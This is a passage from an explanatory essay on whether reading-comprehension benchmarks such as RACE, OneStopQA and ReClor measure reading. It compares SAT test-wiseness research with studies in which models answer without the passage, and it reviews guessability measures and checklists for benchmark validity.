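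If test-wiseness affects scores, teaching it should raise them. The *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002) from FairTest, which campaigns against misuse of the test, describes a 1987 programme in which low-income students practised with computer software. Their combined scores rose by an average of 91 points, 51 of them verbal, and the programme's author credited the teaching of test-wiseness. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, a test is a poor measure if such teaching raises scores without making students better readers. But students often score higher when they retake a test, and FairTest also notes that ETS-sponsored studies found much smaller effects of coaching.

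Test-wiseness could also favour some groups over others. FairTest cites a comparison in which 15-year-old boys had an advantage on multiple-choice exams over written ones, perhaps because they were more willing to guess. If answering without the passage were part of that advantage, boys should be better at it than girls. *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task* (Powers, 1995) reanalysed the data from the eight schools and found that male and female students performed similarly and used similar strategies.

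### One question per passage

The SAT's current format happens to block the two strategies that worked best in the ETS studies. *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* (Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the change, which reached American students in spring 2024. The old paper section had nine passages of 400 to 750 words, each with several questions, while the digital one has 54 passages of 25 to 150 words, each with a single question. A student can no longer check an answer against another question on the same passage or infer a theme from the whole set. If Freedle and Kostin were right about students pooling information across questions, students without the passages should now do considerably worse.

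Other cues remain. The options reveal something about the subject, and a student can eliminate an odd one, prefer a cautious one or already know the answer. Patterson and colleagues, who work for the College Board, did not try the questions without passages, so it is unknown how much these cues help on the digital test.

Their data do bear on whether the lost cues mattered much to students who had the passages. Among nearly 90,000 students who took the paper test in fall 2023 and the digital test the next spring, the two scores correlated at 0.87. Among nearly 100,000 who, a year earlier, had taken the paper test twice, the correlation was 0.89. If combining cues across questions had been a skill distinct from reading and had strongly affected how students ranked on the paper test, removing those cues should have lowered the correlation more. The drop was larger, from 0.69 to 0.63, among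 students with high earlier scores, who are the most likely to have used such strategies. But the digital test also adapts its difficulty to the student, which could have lowered the correlation too, and both scores include writing questions as well as reading.

### From students to machines

Training on answer keys may raise a model's g without raising its k, so there is no reason to expect the two to go together. With human students, one can at least hope that good guessers are also good readers.

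Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the SAT critics' method to machine benchmarks. They complained that researchers who released a dataset, or a new network for it, often did not report how well a system could do without using the question or the passage. For each of five datasets, they kept the network design the same and corrupted the data. In the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. In the passage-only version, they paired each passage and its answer with a randomly chosen question.

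The table gives their results on four of the datasets, using networks that were among the best of the time. The Children's Book Test and Who-did-What ask for a missing word or name, as CNN does, but the system chooses from a short list instead of from every name in a story. The last column shows how much of the network's accuracy above chance remained on whichever of the two corrupted versions it scored higher on.

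| Dataset | Chance (approx.) | Full data | Question only | Passage only | Above-chance accuracy preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 10% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 63% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 10% | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% | 72% |
| Who-did-What (strict version) | 29% | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 61% |
| CNN | 4% | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% | 47% |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | near 0% | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% | 19% |

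Kaushik and Lipton single out SQuAD and CNN as the better-constructed datasets. SQuAD deserves the praise, but CNN's claim to it is weaker. CNN's makers replaced the names in each story with arbitrary labels so that a network could not use what it had learned about a person elsewhere, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that Who-did-What suffered from not doing this. Even so, a network given only the passage scored 38.3% on CNN, where chance is only about 4%, so it could apparently often tell which name would be the answer without knowing the question.

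The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 tasks that a program generated from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. A network that never saw the right question scored above 50% on 14 of them. A network that never saw the right passage scored 91% on one task, compared with 93% for a network given both the right passage and the right question.

Some of the other results reflect weaknesses in the networks more than properties of the data. On a third bAbI task, the network scored 39% with the full data and 60% without the right question. On the Children's Book Test's missing verbs, a simpler network than the one in the table scored 52.5% with the story and 55.7% without it. A correct question cannot make a task harder for a competent reader, so these networks were evidently failing to use the information they were given. High accuracy on corrupted data does show that the answers can be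 found without full reading. But a small gap between corrupted and full data may mean either that the passage adds little or that the network reads badly, and a better reader might show a larger gap.

Kaushik and Lipton recommended that every new dataset come with question-only and passage-only scores, and that anyone who presents a better network report them too. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the network has improved at connecting questions with passages or only at guessing. They feared that researchers had little incentive to comply, since a dataset paper may be more likely to be accepted if it leaves out unflattering results.

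RACE was not among their five datasets. When Berzak and colleagues later removed its passages, RoBERTa still chose the correct answer on nearly half of the items. Researchers normally give a model one RACE item at a time, so RoBERTa could not have used the strategies that worked best for the SAT students. It must have relied on the question and its options, on general knowledge, or on habits of the exam writers that it learned during fine-tuning. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) attributes some of this kind of success to weak distractors.

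Developers of language models had the same suspicion. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher, compared the model's prompted score on RACE with the scores of far smaller models fine-tuned on the benchmark, one with only 223 million parameters. The paper left open whether the small models were better readers or had learned to exploit statistical patterns in the test. Prompted models have since passed 90% on RACE, so a high score does not require fine-tuning on the benchmark's answer keys, though contamination may have helped these models.

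## The case for defining comprehension before testing it

The dispute over the SAT was partly about whether working out a missing passage's theme counts as reading, and no experiment could settle that question. Some researchers expect arguments about machine reading to remain unsettled too until benchmark builders define comprehension and say what a solver that has it would do.

Sugawara and colleagues define comprehension as building the situation model (Kintsch's term for a mental model of what a text is about) that best explains the text and the reader's background knowledge. They do not require machines to build this model the way people do. They also argue that examining a network's internals cannot replace a definition, because even if researchers could trace every step by which the network chose its answer, they would still not know what the questions measure.

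### Messick's six kinds of evidence

Messick divided the evidence for construct validity into six aspects, and Sugawara and colleagues turned each into a requirement for reading benchmarks. The last column compares RACE with each requirement.

| Aspect | What a reading benchmark needs | How RACE compares |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Questions that cover the relevant skills at all three of Kintsch's levels | Varied questions, but no plan for coverage, and two kinds removed for formatting reasons |
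| Substantive | Evidence that solvers reach their answers by the intended process | None, since a solver only picks an option |
| Structural | Scores that match the structure of the ability | One accuracy figure, sometimes split by school level |
| Generalizability | Reliable answer keys, and findings that hold for other datasets and models | Lai and colleagues judged 94.5% of a sample valid, and RoBERTa's skill carried over to OneStopQA |
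| External | Scores that relate as expected to scores on other language tasks | A few models rank similarly on RACE and the Cambridge items |
| Consequential | Models that withstand misleading inputs and social bias in real use | Ordinary exam items give little information about this |

Sugawara and colleagues emphasize the substantive aspect most because comprehension has many hidden steps, and most datasets do not verify that a solver used the intended skill. One of their two proposed remedies is to write questions that resist shortcuts, for example by removing a feature that a question supposedly tests and seeing whether people can still answer. If they can do so with dummy nouns in place of the pronouns, the question does not test whether they can work out what a pronoun refers to.

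The other remedy is to make solvers show more of their work, by explaining an answer or by answering questions about the steps that lead to it. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, already provides the sentences that support each answer, so a tester can check whether a system finds them. This is still evidence about outputs. As Sugawara and colleagues acknowledge, a model can give an explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer. But follow-up questions make success by luck less likely, since a blind guesser has a 1 in 64 chance of getting three four-option questions right.

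Designers can also filter out questions that a simple program answers correctly. The program may rely on a pattern found only in one dataset, which most researchers would call a bias, or on a pattern that holds in everyday life, which is common sense that a good reader should use. The filter removes both kinds of question, so designers have to decide beforehand which knowledge readers may use.

### One passage, three levels

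Sugawara and colleagues illustrate Kintsch's levels with a passage from MCTest. A princess climbs out of the window of a high tower and down the south wall while her mother is asleep. She wanders a long way and finally enters a forest with no electric poles.

The surface-structure question is who climbed out of the castle, which requires only the subject of the first sentence. The textbase question is where the princess wandered after escaping. To answer "forest", a reader has to work out that "she" is the princess and that climbing out of the tower was an escape. The situation-model question is what would have happened if her mother had been awake. The passage doesn't say, so the reader has to imagine that the princess would soon have been caught.

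The levels are harder to tell apart in these questions than in theory. The surface question mentions a castle where the passage has only a tower, so even that question takes a small inference. Sugawara and colleagues concede that a solver might answer the textbase question just by looking for a place. Anyone who sees the situation-model question in multiple-choice form could guess that a wakeful mother would catch a runaway, so a question can call for a situation model and still be easy to answer without one.

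They recommend a rubric, like a teacher's scoring guide, that lists the kinds of understanding a benchmark covers and gives results for each. For the princess questions, a rubric would distinguish a model that fails only when it has to imagine a different situation from one that cannot connect "she" with the princess.

### Starting from what a reader should know

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, start with the content of a passage instead of the skills of a reader. They complain that benchmark designers look for questions that seem hard, which they compare to training as a sprinter by copying whatever gym exercises look hard. They argue that difficulty matters less than whether a system has extracted the information needed for later uses of the text.

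By this standard, one weakness of exams like RACE's is that examiners rarely ask about things every pupil finds obvious. None of the Penny Black questions tests whether the reader knows that Alice held the envelope before she gave it back. A fourteen-year-old who answers the harder questions correctly surely knows this, but a machine that does so may not.

For stories, Dunietz and colleagues propose a "template of understanding" with four groups of questions, which they take from research on what human readers keep track of:

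- Spatial questions are about where people and things are as the story proceeds.
- Temporal questions are about what happens, and in what order.
- Causal questions are about how one event or state physically leads to another.
- Motivational questions are about how beliefs, desires and emotions lead to actions.

They treat every "why" question as a contrast between what happened and some alternative. In one example, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. To fully explain why he went in instead of staying out, an answer must say that he stays dry if he goes in, that he gets wet if he doesn't, and that most dogs prefer to stay dry. The same method works on the Penny Black story. Alice could have paid for the letter, but the signs on the envelope had already given her Tom's news, so she would have spent money and learned nothing new.

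To try out the template, they wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE. The questions formed 98 groups, each with at least two ways of asking for the same information. They gave the questions to XLNet, a 2019 language model that scored 81.75% on RACE after fine-tuning.

| Scoring method | Chance | XLNet | Two human readers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 15% | 37% | 96% |
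| Credit only if every version in a group is right | 4% | 20% | 93% |

These results date from 2020 and provide little evidence about current models. The questions covered content that RACE leaves out, so XLNet may have failed because it lacked a model of the story. But word matching may have misled it instead, because the distractors were unusually deceptive. The writers filled many of them with words that appear near the question's words in the passage. Adding similar distractors to RACE's original questions would have helped to separate the two explanations.

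An older definition leaves the designer much less to decide. In *Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text*, Burges (2013) says that a machine comprehends a text if it can answer every question about the text that most native speakers can answer correctly, and if those speakers would accept each answer as correct and free of irrelevant information. Burges, whose group at Microsoft made MCTest, thought the Turing test had encouraged researchers to build programs that fool people. He also wanted a definition that did not depend on any one test's data.

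This definition covers the obvious questions that examiners skip, and it requires machines to produce answers instead of choosing them. But nobody can ask every possible question about a text, and Burges gives no rule for picking a sample. The template provides one, but only for stories, and it leaves out a story's message. Burges's standard is also low for specialist texts, because a machine could comprehend a physics paper, in his sense, by answering only the questions that most laypeople could. And since he considers only the answers, a machine would get credit for the question about who thought of stamps even if its answer came from earlier information about Rowland Hill instead of the text.

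### What benchmark makers do in practice

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers define what they are measuring. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, they kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They compared GPT-4o mini's judgements with human ones on a sample of 50, then used the model to narrow the set to 522. Expert reviewers kept the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The review does not cover RACE, which was published too early to be included.

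One main reviewer coded each paper for what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims. A second person repeated the review for 46 randomly chosen papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a question with two possible answers, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. The percentages below are therefore approximate.

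Most papers (78.2%) gave a definition, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. While 53.4% of papers gave any evidence of validity, only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark makers, with eight parts:

1. Define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out.
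2. Control for other abilities that affect the score, such as following a required answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of reused material.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items private.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse errors to see whether they reflect the intended ability.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

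RACE does poorly on several of the checklist's recommendations. Its makers had little control over the questions, which other people had written for exams, and kept none of them private. The checklist also recommends testing known weaknesses of language models, such as sensitivity to wording. Dunietz and colleagues asked the same question in several ways, which human exams seldom do.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

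Stating what a test measures also lets researchers predict how its scores should correlate with scores on other tests. They should correlate strongly with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both by measuring several abilities with several methods. With only one method, two tests might correlate only because both are multiple-choice.

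Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looks for both properties with a latent factor model, which explains many observed scores by a few unobserved abilities:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists one model's scores on all the tests, f lists its unobserved abilities (the factors), and e is error. The table L contains a "loading" for each test on each factor, which is how strongly the test's score depends on that ability. If two tests measure reading and a third does not, the first two should have positive loadings on the same factor, and the third should have a smaller loading on it.

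Kearns applied this to 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied puzzles such as keeping track of shuffled objects or detecting sarcasm. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. In the standard analysis, a single factor explained 72% of the variance shared by the sets. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, so Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns included size in the analysis and allowed scores to rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, there were three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But the factors were almost the same when Kearns kept the curve and left size out. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, which weakens the case that this factor reflected only size.

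The study demonstrates a method, but none of its 19 sets is a reading benchmark, so it doesn't test RACE. All 19 are multiple-choice, so it doesn't test the effect of that format either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, with comprehension as one of four capability groups. It then dropped eight benchmarks whose model rankings were unreliable, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions on which the best model scored barely higher than the median one.

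Benchmarks for different capabilities, except summarisation, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability, which indicates poor discriminant validity. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Most of that effect came from benchmarks on which another language model graded free-form answers. Multiple-choice tests did not form a clearly separate group from tests with short answers that a program checks, so the result is weak evidence that RACE's four options distort its rankings.

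Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make any two capability benchmarks correlate. To show that RACE measures reading in particular, a researcher would have to compare it with a reading test in a different format, such as written answers about new passages, and ask how much correlation remains after allowing for general ability. If A is RACE, B is the written test and g is a measure of general ability, the remaining (partial) correlation is

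r(AB, given g) = (r(AB) − r(Ag) × r(Bg)) / √((1 − r(Ag)²)(1 − r(Bg)²))

Suppose both tests correlate at 0.9 with general ability. General ability would then fully explain a correlation as high as 0.81 between them, since the formula gives zero. A correlation of 0.90 would leave 0.47, which would be evidence that the tests share something else. If they share reading ability, then after controlling for general ability, RACE should correlate little with multiple-choice tests that have no passages, such as science or history quizzes. If it still correlated with those tests, the shared element might be skill at multiple choice.

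It is hard to find a measure of general ability that does not depend on reading. Bean and colleagues note that GSM8K's creators attribute part of the difficulty of its school mathematics problems to reading comprehension. Removing everything that RACE shares with such tests could therefore remove reading too. The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. A sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones will produce high correlations almost everywhere, while a sample of only the best models would barely vary on RACE. Even the ideal pattern of correlations would not show how models reach their answers, since two reading tests can be open to the same shortcut.

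### Useful tests without a definition

The RACE paper does not define comprehension in any detail, yet for years the benchmark was useful for separating weaker models from stronger ones. Researchers with different ideas of comprehension could all use it to see that RoBERTa was better than its predecessors. If RACE had been delayed until researchers agreed on a definition, it might still not exist. Even Sugawara and colleagues say they are not offering an "exhaustive and rigid" definition of reading skills. Kearns adds that theories of human abilities may fit language models badly, and would rather start from the scores.

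This is a good defence of using RACE to compare models. Like Cronbach and Meehl's employer with the block test, a developer can use RACE to check whether a new training method helped without knowing what RACE measures. But this does not justify listing RACE under the heading "Reading Comprehension", as NVIDIA does. Deriving factors from scores does not avoid the problem either, because someone still has to name them. Kearns describes a 2023 analysis in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues named one factor "Comprehension", though it drew on tests of factual knowledge, common sense and deduction as well as reading.

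A definition can also be provisional. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of construct validity. For the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models, because research on their internal workings has so far explained mostly narrow behaviours. Messick and his successor Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, which Freiesleben thinks gives too little help in defining the ability. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, which researchers can base on a well-tested theory of human abilities and revise where it does not fit models.

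Cronbach and Meehl noted that the result is ambiguous when two tests fail to correlate. Even a provisional definition of comprehension would reduce that ambiguity. Desai and colleagues faced this problem repeatedly because few benchmark makers had defined precisely what they were testing.

Researchers who disagree about how to define an ability may still agree on what to exclude from it. Bean and colleagues recommend stating such exclusions, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. For a reading test, the obvious exclusion is answering without using the passage. Burges's definition does not rule this out, but most people who call RACE a reading test would. An experimenter can check for it by removing the passage.

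## Can the questions be answered without the passage?

Researchers can check how much a benchmark score depends on the passages by removing them, as the SAT's critics did with students. Experiments that remove or damage part of the input are called ablations. Here, the solver gets only the question and its options, and the researcher compares its accuracy with the 25% expected from blind guessing.

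A model's no-passage accuracy also depends on how the researcher prepares the model. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, expect a model fine-tuned on thousands of questions and options alone to score higher than one trained with passages and tested without them, because only the first has been trained to guess. A model that is prompted rather than fine-tuned on the exam may decline to guess. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, found that Llama 2 often replied that it was difficult to say without seeing the text, so they had to compare the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false".

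Whichever method the researcher uses, the result is only a minimum for how many questions can be answered without the passage. A low score may mean that the questions require the passage, or only that the model tested is bad at guessing.

### STARC and OneStopQA

Berzak and colleagues designed OneStopQA, their test on *Guardian* articles, to do well on this check. They wrote its items under a scheme called STARC (Structured Annotations for Reading Comprehension), which fixes what each of the four options must be:

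- A is the key. To choose it, a reader must understand the critical span, the stretch of passage that holds the information needed to answer. The key normally rewords the span instead of copying it.
- B is a plausible misreading of the critical span.
- C draws on a different stretch of the passage, the distractor span. It may borrow words from there, or state something true that does not answer the question.
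- D sounds plausible but has no support in the passage.

The answer choices are ordered from full comprehension to no sign of it, so wrong answers are informative too. A reader who picks B has probably found the right sentence but misunderstood it, while one who picks D may not have read the passage at all.

In one item, the passage is about a dispute over the right of Bolivia's indigenous people to chew coca leaves. Bolivia has obtained an exemption from a 1961 convention, which the passage describes as the framework for international drugs policy. The question is what the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs was. The correct answer is to regulate international policy on drugs. The other options are to discuss whether indigenous Bolivians should be allowed to chew coca (B), to discuss the legal status of Bolivia's constitution (C), and to negotiate extradition agreements for drug traffickers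 (D).

Even this item is fairly easy to guess. One would expect a convention on drugs to regulate drugs policy, and two of the distractors seem too specific to Bolivia to be the purpose of an international treaty. The option about extradition is the only other plausible answer.

The STARC guidelines also rule out several cues that test-wise students use. The options should be about equally long, and B should not simply be the opposite of the key. An option worded differently from the other three should not be the key more often than it is any other type. The writers avoided questions that require arithmetic, speculation or much outside knowledge. They then tried each question online with 32 people, who guessed an answer, read the paragraph, and answered again with the paragraph hidden. The writers reviewed any question that more than 60% of participants had guessed correctly before reading.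 This limit is lenient, since a question that half the participants guessed correctly would pass.

### What RoBERTa and people could guess

Berzak and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa Large separately on each kind of input in the table. These results date from 2020.

| What RoBERTa received | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Passage and options | 60.8% | 68.8% |
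| Question and options | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| Options only | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| Question, options and only the critical span | – | 87.3% |
| Question, options and the passage without its critical span | – | 41.1% |

RoBERTa scored 82.9% on RACE with the passage and 47.1% without it. Chance is 25%, so it scored 57.9 points above chance with the passage and 22.1 without it, or about 38% as much. On OneStopQA, the corresponding figures are 61.0 and 12.2 points, or 20%. STARC's precautions roughly halved the share of above-chance performance that was possible without the passage.

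RoBERTa answered 40.0% of RACE items correctly from the options alone, and adding the question but not the passage raised its accuracy by only 7.1 points. Without a question or a passage, a solver has little to go on except how the options are worded and how likely each is to be true.

When RoBERTa had the passage but not the question, it answered a larger share of OneStopQA items correctly than RACE items. The passage always states or directly implies the correct answer but never supports D, and RoBERTa chose D only 2.4% of the time. A solver can therefore answer many items by picking the option that agrees with the text. This weakness in the questions differs from being answerable without the passage, because the solver still has to read the text.

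The best evidence that RoBERTa used the passages in OneStopQA comes from tests on the critical span, the part of each paragraph that a human writer had marked as necessary for answering the question. The span averages 38 words, in paragraphs of about 126. Adding the whole paragraph to the question and options raised accuracy by 48.8 points, and removing just the critical span lowered it by 44.9 points. RoBERTa did as well with the critical span alone as with the whole paragraph. It therefore depended on the span, though these results don't show how it used it.

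Berzak and colleagues also paid people online to guess the answers, with a bonus for each correct one. They collected three guesses on each of 648 items from RACE and 648 from OneStopQA. People guessed about 39% of the RACE items and 32% of the OneStopQA items correctly. This was better than chance on both, but worse than RoBERTa, which had been trained for the task.

People and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 18% of the RACE items and 12% of the OneStopQA items. If their successes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about the same, at 18.5% (0.471 × 0.393) on RACE and 11.9% (0.372 × 0.319) on OneStopQA. The items that RoBERTa guessed correctly were therefore no easier than average for people. Berzak and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned statistical patterns in the training questions that people can't easily spot.

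That may be right, but people don't agree much with one another either when they guess. Säuberli and Clematide had six native German speakers judge answer options with and without the text. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.68 with the text and 0.14 without it, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. The second figure is unreliable because each person guessed on only a third of the items. Still, if people's guesses overlap so little with each other, a low overlap between people and a model is weak evidence that the model uses different kinds of cues.

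### Why RoBERTa may still have read the passages

The 38% figure does not show how often RoBERTa ignored the passage. The model that guessed without the passages was trained separately from the model that had them, and the second may have found an answer in the text even where the first could guess it.

The two RACE scores imply that RoBERTa used the passage to correctly answer between about 36% and 83% of the items. Having the passage raised accuracy by 35.8 points, so it must have changed the answer from wrong to right on at least that share of items. The upper limit is RoBERTa's accuracy with the passage, since it may have used the passage for every item it got right.

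The formula from the SAT dispute, score = k + (1 − k)g, gives a figure within this range. Here k is the share of items RoBERTa understood and g is its accuracy when guessing on the rest. If it guessed blindly (g = 0.25), its score of 82.9% implies that it understood 77% of the items. If it guessed as well as the no-passage model did (g = 0.471), it understood 68%. Assuming blind guessing would then overstate the share it understood by only nine points. But the formula assumes that the items RoBERTa didn't understand were as easy to guess as the others, and nobody has checked this.

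### Measuring how guessable a single item is

An average of 47% could mean that every item is slightly guessable, or that some are very guessable and the rest are sound. An exam writer needs to know which items to fix. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales propose two measures for identifying them, both based on the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

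The effective number of options describes how undecided a model is when it has no passage. It comes from the entropy H of the model's probabilities p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, and effective number of options = 2^H

A model that assigns equal probability to all four options has an entropy of 2 bits and four effective options, while one that assigns all the probability to a single option has an entropy of zero and one effective option. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, which gives about 2.6 effective options. In one RACE++ item, the question is the name of Mina's sister and the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A solver who rules out David and has no preference among the others has exactly three effective options.

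The other measure is the fall in entropy when the model gets the passage. Suppose the probabilities in the first example change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Entropy falls from 1.36 to 0.24 bits, so the passage removes 1.12 bits of uncertainty. Liusie, Raina and Gales regard items with a large fall as candidates for good comprehension questions.

This measure can miss items where the passage matters a great deal. If a model puts 0.7 on a distractor without the passage and 0.7 on the key with it, the passage has changed the answer from wrong to right, but entropy has not changed. Entropy even rose for a few items, and the no-passage model did badly on these. They tended to be items where the passage conflicts with general knowledge, which makes them unusually good tests of reading.

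Liusie, Raina and Gales fine-tuned ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, on three benchmarks, with and without the passages. RACE++ is RACE with college-level exams added, CosmosQA tests common sense about short texts, and ReClor consists of logical reasoning questions from graduate admission exams. All three use questions with four options.

| Benchmark | With passage | Without passage | Above-chance accuracy available without the passage |
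|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 85.0% | 57.3% | 54% |
| CosmosQA | 84.5% | 68.5% | 73% |
| ReClor | 69.8% | 51.8% | 60% |

ELECTRA's no-passage accuracy on RACE++ is ten points higher than RoBERTa's on RACE. The college exams in RACE++ may be easier to guess, but ELECTRA may also be better at guessing, particularly since its figures combine three trained copies of the model. No-passage accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the benchmark, and it can rise as models improve.

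Some of the guessing skill carried over between benchmarks. A model trained to guess on RACE++ scored 54.0% on CosmosQA without passages, so it can't have relied only on the habits of Chinese exam writers. It did much worse on ReClor (34.8%), where general knowledge probably helps less.

Three graduate students answered 200 questions without passages to test whether people could guess the same items as the model. They scored 92% on the 100 items where the model had the fewest effective options and 32% on the 100 where it had the most. On another 100 items, the passage raised their accuracy by about 70 points where the measure predicted a large benefit and by less than 25 where it predicted a small one. The 100 most guessable items are less than 2% of the RACE++ test set, so people and models could agree about those and still agree little about the rest. That could explain why these results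 seem to conflict with the chance-level overlap that Berzak and colleagues found.

Säuberli and Clematide use a simpler measure, text informativity, which is good readers' accuracy with the text minus their accuracy without it. They applied it to items from a German news course for foreign learners, scoring each option as true or false, so chance was 50% and a perfect item would score 0.50. Items written by people scored 0.29 when people answered them and 0.27 when GPT-4 did, which suggests that a model can replace human readers here. When people answered items written by models, GPT-4's items scored 0.26 and Llama 2's scored 0.19.

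The most guessable items were about widely known news events. Questions about the text itself, such as what it says about a subject, were harder to guess because several options could be true of the world. Säuberli and Clematide also asked people to rate each item's quality and to consider whether it could be answered without the text. The ratings tended to be higher for items that were more answerable with the text, but showed no clear relation to how guessable the items were. Reviewers may therefore overlook guessable items unless someone tries to answer them without the passage.

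### Items from Cambridge exams

Nobody knows how carefully schools tested RACE's questions. Cambridge's examiners try out theirs on native speakers as well as students, so Cambridge questions should be harder to guess. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023) tested this with ELECTRA models trained on RACE++, using 448 Cambridge questions at levels from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (close to native).

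| Level | Items | With passage | Without passage | Gain from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 115 | 90.4% | 50.4% | 40.0 points |
| B2 | 222 | 73.4% | 48.6% | 24.8 points |
| C1 | 72 | 56.9% | 51.4% | 5.5 points |
| C2 | 39 | 64.1% | 48.7% | 15.4 points |

Overall, the no-passage model answered 222 of the 448 items correctly (49.6%), compared with 59.4% on RACE++. Since it had never trained on Cambridge items, it can't have learned the habits of Cambridge's writers from their answer keys. Careful trials with students evidently don't prevent guessing, perhaps because the students in the trials always have the passage.

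No-passage accuracy was almost the same at every level. Liusie and colleagues take this as evidence that the higher-level exams are harder because their passages are harder to understand. The pattern fits that view, since no-passage scores should have fallen from B1 to C2 if the lower-level questions had been easier to guess.

The gain of 5.5 points at C1 is only four items out of 72. It is probably small because the model made poor use of the passages, as some of Kaushik and Lipton's networks did, rather than because the questions hardly depend on them. Much stronger models now answer about 96% of Cambridge items correctly with the passage, so the passages must contain most of the information needed.

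### How accuracy changes with part of the passage

Raina and colleagues gave a model trained on full RACE++ passages only part of each passage, varying the amount in steps of 10%. On RACE++, CosmosQA and ReClor, accuracy rose roughly linearly as the model saw more of the text. They infer that the information needed to answer is spread evenly through the passages.

This is true of the benchmarks as a whole, but a single item may still depend on one sentence. Suppose each item has one critical span, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the passage. Each extra tenth of the text would then include the spans for another tenth of the items, so average accuracy would rise in a straight line even though no item needed more than a sentence or two. OneStopQA's marked spans make it possible to distinguish items that depend on a short span from items that depend on more of the passage, which average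 accuracy on partial passages can't do.

The same experiment included IBM-Debater, a set of 200 speeches on 50 controversial topics, where the task is to say whether a speech argues for or against its topic. Each topic has equal numbers of speeches on each side, so the answer can't be inferred from the question, and the no-passage model scored exactly 50%, which is chance. The model scored 64.5% with only the first fifth of the transcript, almost as much as with all the text it could take in (65.0%), and 52.5% with only the last fifth. The speakers apparently reveal their side early, so a solver needs some of the speech but not most of it.

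The balanced design suggests a general remedy, which is to pair the same question and options with several passages and make each option the correct answer equally often. General knowledge then cannot raise no-passage accuracy above chance. Such a design is easy to arrange for speeches on two sides of a topic, but much harder for a story like the Penny Black one, where the questions make sense with only one passage.

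### Precautions in ReClor and QuALITY

Other benchmark makers have accepted that some items will be guessable and tried to identify them. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 questions, most of them from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. Even in these professionally written exams, the keys were slightly longer than the distractors, averaging 23.1 words or word pieces against 21.8. Certain words were also clues. "Motive" appeared 23 times in the options, and 65% of those appearances were in keys, although only a quarter of all options are keys.

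Yu and colleagues trained five language models on the options alone, four times each with different random starting points. They classed a test item as EASY if any of the models answered it correctly all four times. A single model guessing at random would do this on only 0.4% of items (0.25⁴). This put 440 of the 1,000 test items in the EASY set and the other 560 in the HARD set. They kept both sets in the benchmark, so anyone can compare a model's accuracy on the two.

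| Solver | Input | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | options only | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa Large | everything | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| RoBERTa Large, first fine-tuned on RACE | everything | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Graduate students | everything | 57.1% | 67.2% |

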